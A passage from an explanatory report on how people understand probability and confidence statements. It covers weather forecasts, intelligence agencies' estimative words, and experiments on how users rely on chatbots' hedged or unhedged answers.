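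Comparing the odds with a typical night got people to act, but it is poorly suited to everyday use. On the other nights of the game, students who saw odds had the highest costs of the three groups. LeClerc advises using such comparisons only to persuade people to take precautions. This makes it hard to decide how to report a small chance of something serious, such as the 10% probability of cancer at which surgeons commonly consider the bigger operation. The plainest format may lead to too little action, but using the more vivid one is a form of advocacy.

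### A review of 327 studies

LeClerc's main result, that people do better with a probability than without one, fits the wider literature. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) reviewed 327 studies in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, with funding from NOAA, the US agency that runs the National Weather Service. In nearly all the studies that compared forecasts with and without a probability, including one improved people's decisions, trust or understanding. A later journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, adds the condition that the forecaster presents the probability well. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, came to a similar view after bringing together 25 years of research, according to the WMO's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026).

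Ripberger and colleagues also graded the quality of the evidence. Two researchers scored every study from 1 to 3 on whether its results would hold for the wider public, whether it isolated a cause, and how relevant it was to weather hazards. Studies of how people understand and use probabilities scored very well on average, but studies of verbal phrases such as "likely" generally scored poorly. Studies of numerical formats were better at isolating causes, because many were experiments, but their participants rarely resembled the US population. They found the least research on how different kinds of people respond to the same information.

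These grades don't measure how independent the studies are. The review cites fifteen studies for its central claim that probabilities work better than single-value forecasts, and Susan Joslyn is an author of at least eight of them. Joslyn also supervised LeClerc's dissertation, and several experiments from that laboratory use versions of the same salting game. The finding has been repeated many times, but by fewer than fifteen separate teams.

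Some of the evidence comes from other tasks. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, participants decided whether to close schools ahead of possible snow. Half saw the probability of at least six inches, the depth at which closing was the right choice. They made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted depth, and they lost less trust when forecasts were inaccurate. Forecasts that changed from one day to the next increased trust, perhaps because the changes alerted people to the uncertainty.

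In that experiment, the researchers chose the event that mattered for the decision and stated its probability. Klockow McClain (2024) noted in *The Anatomy of a Forecast* that the studies in a recent summary of this literature all similarly specified what participants had to decide and what the probability referred to. Outside the laboratory, people often have to work out both for themselves.

### Which event a "30% chance of rain" refers to

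Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. They could choose between rain for 30% of the time, rain in 30% of the region, and rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. The last is the standard meaning, and the only one under which it might not rain at all. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only between a fifth and a third did, and the most common answer was rain for 30% of the time. Some people interpreted the forecast in other ways, for example as meaning that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

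The Dutch had been getting rain probabilities since 1975, but they understood them no better than people in cities where the mass media didn't report them. The forecasters were partly to blame, because the Dutch weather service's website explained the percentages partly as the forecaster's certainty and partly as how widespread the rain would be.

Juanchich and Sirota (2019), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, argued that the question's wording had misled people. "Rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow" is a strange phrase, and the 92 Americans who rated the possible answers found it the hardest to understand and picture. Juanchich and Sirota replaced it with a description of how forecasters get the number, by running many simulations of tomorrow's weather and counting how many produce rain. With this wording, 67% of those who picked one of the listed answers got it right, compared with 53%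 in an earlier study that used the "days" wording. In answer to a separate question, 73% recognized that it might not rain at all.

That is a real improvement, but Ripberger and colleagues overstate it by writing that "the vast majority" could then interpret the forecast correctly. In their online sample of 114, which includes people who wrote in their own answer, 59% chose the right one. The new wording may also have hidden a different mistake. In a pilot for *Not as gloomy as we thought*, 29% of people thought the "simulations" answer referred to forecasters' opinions. The main study didn't offer forecasters' opinions as a separate answer, so people who thought the forecast was based on them could have chosen the correct answer by accident.

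The two sides disagree about how common the confusion is, but much less about its source. People know roughly how big 30% is but not what it is 30% of, and when a forecast leaves this out, they may guess. The same confusion can arise when a chatbot reports 70% confidence and the user doesn't know whether that refers to the whole answer or only to its main point.

How much the confusion matters depends on the decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The averages were 56% for those who chose "days", 54% for "time" and 51% for "region", so the misreading barely affected what people said they would do. But a farmer who takes a 20% chance of rain to mean that it will certainly rain for part of the day might put off a harvest needlessly.

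### Students, small stakes and instant feedback

LeClerc's players were mostly about 19 years old and could expect to win $5 to $10 for playing well. Larger stakes might have made them think harder about the costs and might also have made false alarms more annoying, since real precautions can mean closing a business or leaving home. Every group played for the same small prizes, so the comparison between formats is safer to generalize than the size of the mistakes.

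The feedback was also unusually good. Players saw the result immediately after each of the 120 nights, so they could learn how reliable the forecasts were. People deciding whether to flee a hurricane may face that choice only a few times in their lives. But frequent feedback can also mislead. LeClerc cites research in which people who learned about rare events from experience treated them as less likely than people who had read the odds did. In this game, a player who skipped the salt whenever the chance of freezing was 20% would see no freeze on about four of every five such nights.

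*Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) describes efforts by the German weather service to introduce probabilities to emergency managers, road crews and electricity grid operators. It cites an earlier survey that asked emergency managers how likely a storm would have to be before they began to prepare. About 30% said they would start at a 50% chance, and about 35% said they would start at 70%. A warning issued at one fixed probability could not suit both groups, which is a good argument for giving managers the probability and letting them decide.

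The survey can't show whether those cutoffs were wise. A manager with few staff may have good reason to wait for a 70% chance, because calling people in for nothing is expensive. Another may feel that acting makes sense only when a storm is more likely than not. In the salting game, a cutoff of 31% was plainly a mistake, because everybody knew the costs. In real life, an observer who sees only that cutoff can't tell whether it reflects a considered judgment about values or an error in reasoning.

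The advice-only format may not fail in real warnings, either. After Britain's red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96% of people in the area knew about it and 97% of those took action, according to the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*. These figures come from the Met Office's own survey after the event, and a red warning is hard to ignore. But the people who received it also had years of experience with the forecaster, while LeClerc's students had first seen their aid a few minutes earlier.

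### Public trust in AI weather forecasts

AI forecasts don't yet have that history. The Met Office asked over 6,000 UK adults about forecasts from physics-based models, which calculate how the atmosphere will change, and about possible future AI forecasts. Around 80% said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, and around 40% with AI forecasts. The gap was about the same for everyday decisions as for important ones. Of those surveyed, 78% rated physics-based forecasts as accurate, and 45% expected AI forecasts to be accurate.

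Part of that gap comes from people who don't know what to expect of AI forecasts. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about a fifth of respondents said they didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with under 1% for existing forecasts. Among the rest, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate. That is still well short of 78%, but the gap is much smaller. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism", since few people have had a chance to see how well AI forecasts do.

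TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* reports that only 30% of respondents were "very confident" in established forecasts, and 11% in AI forecasts. People who doubt AI forecasts may still support using AI in forecasting. *The Great Trust Deficit*, a slide presentation, quotes a Pew Research Center finding that 74% of people think AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather.

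The Met Office survey measured what people expect of a technology that most of them haven't knowingly used. It didn't give them a forecast to act on, so it can't show whether they would treat a 25% chance of ice differently if an AI had produced it. The students LeClerc tested reported more trust when they saw probabilities, but their trust ratings didn't always match their behavior. In the false-alarm experiment, the aid that recommended acting only when the chance of freezing reached 40% got some of the highest trust ratings but had no influence on students' decisions.

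People may also find it hard to tell which forecasts are AI forecasts. The Met Office doesn't yet issue forecasts made by AI models alone, but it has long used machine learning in parts of the process and plans to combine AI models with conventional ones. So some of the confidence respondents expressed in the existing forecasts was in forecasts that machine learning had helped produce.

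## Words, numbers and implied advice: evidence from intelligence estimates

Intelligence analysts estimate the chances of invasions and coups from incomplete and sometimes deceptive information. Unlike weather forecasters, who report percentages and learn by the next day whether it rained, they mostly report those chances in words such as "likely". Their agencies have argued over this practice since the 1950s, and researchers have tested parts of the argument on military officers, civilian officials and the public. The advisors in these experiments are human and usually fictional, but the results are relevant to AI because chatbots can also call outcomes "unlikely".

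### Kent's scale and the current US standard

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked one of the estimate's authors, Sherman Kent, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, much higher than the policy planners had assumed. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

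Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by drawing up a scale. The first version had eleven phrases, but they dropped it because the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions. The second had five. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He also wanted writers never to modify the word, which ruled out "serious possibility".

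The current US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood must use the directive's terms. The table lists them beside the nearest phrases on Kent's scale.

| Directive 203 | Range | Kent's scale | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
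| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

Other organizations define the same words differently. "Likely" means 60% to 90% at NATO and anything above 66% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the ten-class prompt for language models, "likely" means only 60% to 70%. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" in US intelligence estimates and "unlikely" at NATO, and Kent's scale has no term for it.

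Even a reader who has memorized the scale may not get enough information to make a decision. "Very unlikely" covers probabilities from 5% to 20%, and a surgeon with a decision threshold of 10% would operate at one end of that range but not at the other.

### The analysts' case against percentages

Percentages would avoid these problems, but many analysts dislike them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) collects the main objections. A leading textbook on intelligence warns that numbers convey a precision that does not exist. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate explained that it used words because numerical ratings would imply more rigor than intended. Given numbers, officials might act on guesswork because it looked scientific, or stop looking for more evidence. Another worry is that people who naturally think about uncertainty in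 words will make mistakes when they have to use numbers.

Another, less respectable reason for using vague phrases is that an analyst who wrote "a serious possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Kent thought that analysts, consciously or not, looked for expressions that would relieve them of responsibility.

The objection about weak evidence applies to words as much as to numbers, because "likely" hides how thin the evidence is just as well as "60%" does. In either case, an analyst with thin evidence has reason to describe it, for example by reporting "about 60%, from a single source". The claims about how people react to numbers are different, because an agency or a researcher can test them.

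In the 1970s, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the trial that began in January 1976. Analysts added a percentage to their judgments and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most respondents favored the percentages, which they felt made the judgments more credible, but few liked the letters. The agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in one series of reports.

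The practice seems to have lasted only until about the end of the decade. Marchio found no definitive explanation for its end, but considers the departure of its supporters one of the most important reasons. Some analysts had complained of false precision, and one recalled that the agency did not consistently track whether judgments turned out to be accurate. Without such a record, nobody could check whether events that an analyst rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. There was also little demand for numbers from outside the agency. Most of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed for a study published in 1977 seemed content with words, although they admitted that the words meant different things to different readers.

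### What readers take the words to mean

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey published alongside Kent's article, reported general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

Publishing a scale does not solve the problem if people don't consult it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, cite a study of climate reports in which participants clicked the link to the scale only one time in eight. Their own experiment tested three ways of presenting the Directive 203 ranges. They showed 924 members of the public sentences from real US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. One group saw only the words. The others could open the scale in a new window, see the range by hovering over the word, or read it in brackets after the word.

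Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by its overlap with the official range, as a share of everything the two ranges covered together. The average was 32% with words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. The other two formats helped much less. The measure is harsh, since somebody who took "likely" to mean 60–70% would score only 40% against the official 55–80%, despite having understood it quite well. It also favors the bracketed format because participants could get a perfect score by copying the range, though copying it would still show that they had received the right numbers.

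Seeing the scale in advance is not enough either. In a later experiment with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States, participants saw NATO's scale, in some cases without its numbers, and then read a fictional analyst's forecast about a group of endangered civilians. When the forecast gave only a word, the median estimate was at or close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Many of these participants answered exactly 50%, perhaps because they had no idea, and without them both medians fell within NATO's ranges. Participants who got a numerical range distinguished the two levels much better, and adding the word to the range made no further difference.

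A person who reads "likely" in a chatbot's answer usually can't look up what range of probabilities the word stands for. Even if a developer has defined the word in the model's instructions, the user doesn't see the definition. These experiments suggest that chatbots should give the number, with or without the word.

### How a phrase can imply advice

Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a lump is malignant at 10%. "There's a small chance that it's cancer" and "It's unlikely to be cancer" are both fair descriptions, but the first directs attention to the cancer and sounds like a reason for a biopsy, while the second directs attention to its absence and suggests that the patient can go home. Psychologists call this directionality. Kent had noticed it in 1964, in a footnote about reporting a 30% chance of something important. Such a chance is highly significant, but an analyst who calls the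 event "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than intended.

In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) tested the effect with a fictional financial advisor. In the larger of their two experiments, 601 participants read that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 25% chance" or "about a 75% chance" of doing so. They rated how clearly the forecast conveyed the probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation to invest or not to invest, although the advisor had made none.

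Participants thought that "unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and thought the reverse of "about a 25% chance". The differences were smaller at the high probability, and the difference for "likely" could have been due to chance. That fits the explanation, because "likely" and "75%" both point toward the stock rising.

The paper contradicts itself on whether "unlikely" conveyed a clearer recommendation than "25%". According to the results section, the number was clearer, but according to the discussion, the word was. The discussion is probably right. If the number had been clearer about both the recommendation and the probability, numbers would have outperformed words by a wide margin overall, and the analysis shows no such effect.

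Participants then learned that they had acted on the forecast and what had happened to the stock. After a low forecast, they found the advisor more credible for having given a number if the stock rose, and for having written "unlikely" if it didn't. At the high probability, the format made no difference. The smaller experiment, with 258 people, showed the same pattern. People seem to have judged the advisor largely by whether the advice they inferred from the forecast worked out, which is a poor test of a single probability.

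Participants asked to translate "unlikely" into a number gave an average of 48%. The word may have led some of them to report the chance that the stock would *not* rise, which an earlier question had asked about, instead of the chance that it would.

Collins and Mandel recommend separating forecasts from advice by giving the forecast as a number and arguing openly for any advice. Under the fact/value split, an advisor who writes "unlikely" may have given a recommendation without meaning to, and without knowing the consequences the reader faces. A number reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. "About a 75% chance" conveyed a recommendation about as clearly as "likely" did, and in the road-salting game, a percentage made players less careful about extreme cold than a temperature forecast alone did.

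### Whether numbers make officials reckless

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser directly tested the analysts' fears about false precision. Their participants included 208 students at the National War College and 199 at Air University, two US military institutions. Most were officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were mainly civilian officials and foreign officers. Another 1,458 people took part online.

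The War College and online groups considered three fictional proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Each proposal had pessimistic, neutral and optimistic versions. The Air University group saw only the neutral version of the hostage rescue. The researchers randomly assigned people to read the probabilities as words or as percentages, so some read "likely" where others read "65%". Everyone rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. The table shows how much support for acting changed when percentages replaced words. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

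| Proposal | War College | Air University | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.92* | −0.81* | −0.98* |
| Hostage rescue, all versions | −0.32 | | −0.74* |
| Drone strike, all versions | −0.08 | | −0.35* |
| Aid to local forces, all versions | +0.09 | | −0.26* |
| All proposals | −0.10 | | −0.45* |

Percentages did not significantly increase support for any proposal, even in the optimistic versions, where an exaggerated respect for numbers should have helped most. This is evidence against the idea that percentages make guesswork look like science. People given percentages were also more willing to wait for more information. At Air University, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

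The results are good evidence that numbers don't make decision makers reckless, but weaker evidence that numbers make professionals more cautious. The War College group showed no significant change overall. Among professionals, the effect comes from a single scenario, the neutral hostage rescue, where all three groups reacted almost identically.

The probabilities in that scenario may explain the extra caution. The hostages had a 65% chance of being at the suspected site, and if they were there, special forces had an 80% chance of getting them out alive. Multiplying the two gives a 52% chance of success. "Likely" and "very likely" sound much better than that, and readers can't multiply words. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the extra caution came from thinking harder about the risks or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers. They also can't tell whether it was an improvement,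 because a colonel who values the hostages' lives more highly can reasonably accept a lower chance of success.

### Overconfidence when people produce the numbers

A second experiment gave more support to the fear that people make mistakes with numbers. The War College group and 1,561 people online answered questions such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages, and others chose from seven terms. To compare them fairly, the researchers converted all the answers to a common set of values and computed Brier scores. Those who used percentages scored worse than those who used terms, by 14% in the War College group and 11% online.

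The main reason was overconfidence. The officials' estimates averaged 26 points from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points when they used words. Someone who is nearly sure may write 95% but settle for "very likely" when choosing from a list.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The seven terms divided the scale evenly, so "remote" covered everything up to 14%. A person who believed the chance was 10% might have found "remote" too strong and picked "very unlikely". The researchers would have recorded a more moderate estimate than that person intended. When the researchers rescored the answers using the meanings people typically give to such words, the gap shrank to 6% among the officials and 4% online.

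The effect was also concentrated among the worst estimators. Among people who scored better than the median, the format made no significant difference. Friedman and colleagues therefore expect training to help, and cite evidence that even an hour of it markedly reduces overconfidence. They also cite a study of real intelligence estimates that found analysts were, if anything, underconfident. The experiment therefore gives agencies little reason to keep the numbers from readers, though it does give them a reason to train analysts and track their accuracy, which the 1970s trial failed to do consistently.

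### A probability and the confidence behind it

Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, President Obama asked advisers how likely it was that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, retell the exchange from Morell's memoir. When Obama asked why the numbers differed, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials had had a run of successes and trusted their methods. Morell had become wary of circumstantial evidence after working on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

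If both of them had answered "likely", Obama might never have learned that they disagreed. With numbers, he could also tell whether the disagreement mattered to his decision. If he thought the raid worthwhile at any chance above 50%, he could have approved it on either estimate, but if he required 80%, he would have had to decide whom to believe.

Intelligence agencies often report "confidence" separately from probability. An analyst's confidence describes how well supported a probability is, unlike a language model's stated confidence. Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

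Keeping probability and confidence in separate sentences has not ended the confusion. A paper from the National Intelligence University, written around 2019, found that the agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels meant. It gives "almost certainly will invade" with "low confidence" as an example of a nonsensical judgment. But the CIA director gave President Bush much the same combination in 2007. Analysts were virtually certain that a building in Syria was part of a weapons program, but they could find no other part of the program. The director therefore reported low confidence, and Bush decided not to strike.

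Friedman and Zeckhauser can make sense of that briefing because they split confidence into separate questions. One is how much reliable evidence there is about the case itself, rather than general background knowledge. The analysts in 2007 had a strong inference but little direct evidence, which matters to a government that must justify an attack. Another is how far reasonable experts disagree, as they did over Abbottabad. They also ask how much the estimate might change with more investigation, which matters when deciding whether to act now or wait. Obama first heard about the compound in the fall of 2010 and asked for more intelligence. By the spring, the CIA had run out of practical ways to get it, and the risk that the occupants would leave was growing.

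To test whether officials use these distinctions, the researchers gave 223 people at the National War College three more fictional decisions. In one, analysts put the chance that hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. The researchers also varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their estimate. Support for acting depended on the probability, the amount of disagreement and the prospect of learning more. The effect of the amount of reliable evidence narrowly missed statistical significance.

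When investigation could change the estimate, average support for waiting was above 5 on the seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When it couldn't, support for waiting fell to 4.31 if the analysts agreed, but only to 5.01 if they disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser see this as a sensible way to handle uncertainty. But it is unclear what the officials would gain by waiting when the analysts did not expect to learn much and the rebels might move the hostages in the meantime. Still, these officials responded to plain statements about the evidence behind a probability, whereas the Pentagon's readers in 1976 had seen little use in a letter grade.

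## How people read a chatbot's expressed confidence

Most chatbot users never see a probability and have to judge from the text alone whether to believe an answer. Some studies of that judgment ask people how likely an answer is to be right, while others record whether people adopt the answer or ask how much they trust the system. These measures can give different results.

### Users' confidence and the model's

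*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a language model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high school physics, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities and did not show it to participants.

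In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of confidence (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Model's confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the participants. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This overestimate is less surprising, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would overestimate these models however carefully they read the explanations.

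In the second experiment, with another 179 people, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, regardless of the model's actual confidence. Each step up in wording clearly raised participants' confidence, whichever model had written the text. To estimate the effect of wording that reflected the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations.

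However, participants' own answers did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little when people don't have a better one and can't look it up. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose their own answers, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Longer explanations

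The second experiment also varied the length of the text. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Some participants saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

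Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially. Most participants also knew little about the subjects, so they may have had few other clues. Writing at length about physics may be some evidence that a person knows physics, but it is poor evidence that a language model does, because a model can write a hundred fluent words about a wrong answer.

Explanations can help when readers are able to check them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first asked 27 people to work out the missing part of visual patterns. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation, in words or as a heatmap, barely changed accuracy (49%) but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

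The researchers then gave 80 other people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Here the AI's written explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, although the AI was right only 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% of those who saw only its answer. This is probably because readers can compare a verbal argument with the question line by line, which is harder with a description of a visual pattern. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

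### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The phrasing of a hedge may also matter. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people in the United States in September 2023. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw a fictional AI search engine's responses, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight responses were wrong.

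One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, a randomly chosen half of the responses began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
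| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and confidence and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, none of them significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures, so the results do not show that chatbots should hedge in the first person rather than impersonally.

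Comparing hedged and unhedged responses within each group gives the opposite ranking. In the impersonal group, participants agreed with 84.7% of unhedged responses and 70.9% of hedged ones. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people wary of the whole system, while "It's not clear" made them wary only of that answer. Participants' comments fit this explanation, as about 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group.

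In an exploratory analysis, the hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, even though they contained no information about which answers were wrong. Impersonal hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers from 67% to 52% and with right answers from 95% to 83%. First-person hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers from 56% to 48% and with right answers from 92% to 89%. The larger drops for wrong answers probably came from people checking the answers. People who saw a first-person hedge searched the internet for 34% of those questions, compared with 23% when the response had no hedge. An uninformative hedge can therefore help if people have time to look things up.

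### The same phrase in different settings

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *REL-A.I* that how much people rely on a phrase such as "I'm pretty sure" depends on its context, so a developer's measurement from one setting may not hold in another. In their trivia game, participants saw a question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say that they would look it up later. Hiding the answer isolates the effect of the phrase, though real users can also judge the answer itself. The phrases came from models from 2023 and earlier, and each experiment had 50 participants.

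In one experiment, each participant played with two AI agents. Both agents used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure" in 20 of their 30 replies. In the other ten, one agent used strong phrases such as "I'm certain" and the other used weak ones such as "It could be". Participants relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57% of the time when they came from the hesitant one. They seem to have compared each phrase with the agent's usual way of talking, taking "pretty sure" as a sign of doubt from the confident agent and of confidence from the hesitant one. People could therefore rely differently on two chatbots that are both right 70% of the time when they write "pretty sure".

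Participants also relied on moderate phrases more often for mathematics questions (58% to 60% of the time) than for questions about philosophy, religion and law (50% to 53%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation.

The evidence that a friendly persona increases reliance is weaker. Opening with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" increased ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% on average, but increased reliance by less than 2%. The paper also reports that people rely 30% more on agents they see as more competent. That figure compares users who formed different impressions of the same agent, so it can't show that the impression caused the reliance.

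*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found that people's response to a hedge depends on the language. When asked to express its confidence, GPT-4o used weak phrases in 59% of its Japanese replies but only about 4% of its English ones. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese speakers from overreliance. When bilingual people played a trivia game in both languages, they were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than its English translation. A hedge is weaker evidence of doubt in a language where hedging is normal.

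### Whether warnings reduce reliance on wrong answers only

Getting people to rely less on a chatbot is easy, but getting them to reject only its wrong answers is harder. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of doing this on 400 people. Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had selected to include both good and bad answers, and answered again.

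One group saw the advice unchanged, and another saw it with a disclaimer that they should verify the information. A third saw it with colored highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw the advice without its final answer and had to work that out from the reasoning. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. Participants followed the advice if they switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT, or moved their estimate for the jars any distance toward the AI's number. Asterisks mark significant differences from the unchanged advice.

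| Advice | LSAT: followed helpful advice | LSAT: followed unhelpful advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38%* | 93% | 77% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37%* | 67%* | 57%* |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting and leaving out the answer made people follow less of the unhelpful advice. They also seem to have followed less of the helpful advice, though that drop was not statistically significant. On the jars, leaving out the answer clearly made people follow less of both kinds of advice. Many people apparently kept their own estimate to avoid doing the last step of the arithmetic.

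Only the disclaimer seems to have helped people choose which advice to follow, and only on the LSAT, where the ratio of following helpful advice to following unhelpful advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62. The evidence is weak because the result was only just significant (p = 0.04) and Bo and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The disclaimer was also the same for every answer, so any benefit must have come from closer reading, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. None of the three methods significantly changed the accuracy of participants' final answers.

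Only highlighting gave people information about the model's uncertainty, yet it did not do best. The highlights relied on token probabilities, which also reflect the choice of wording, and participants learned only that the colored words were "uncertain", not how the researchers had chosen them. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the unchanged version.

### When a chatbot gives only an answer

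Language models rarely express confidence unless a prompt asks them to. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on plain answers even more than on answers introduced by phrases such as "I'm certain". A person who knows the capital of Kiribati just says "Tarawa", so readers may assume that a chatbot giving a one-word answer knows it equally well.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how such answers affect people's willingness to admit ignorance. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants had access to brief answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time because the researchers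 had chosen questions to make it fail. In the fourth experiment (Study 3), participants who could earn money for accuracy saw a reminder of the payment before every question. In the last (Study 4), the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | | |
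| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

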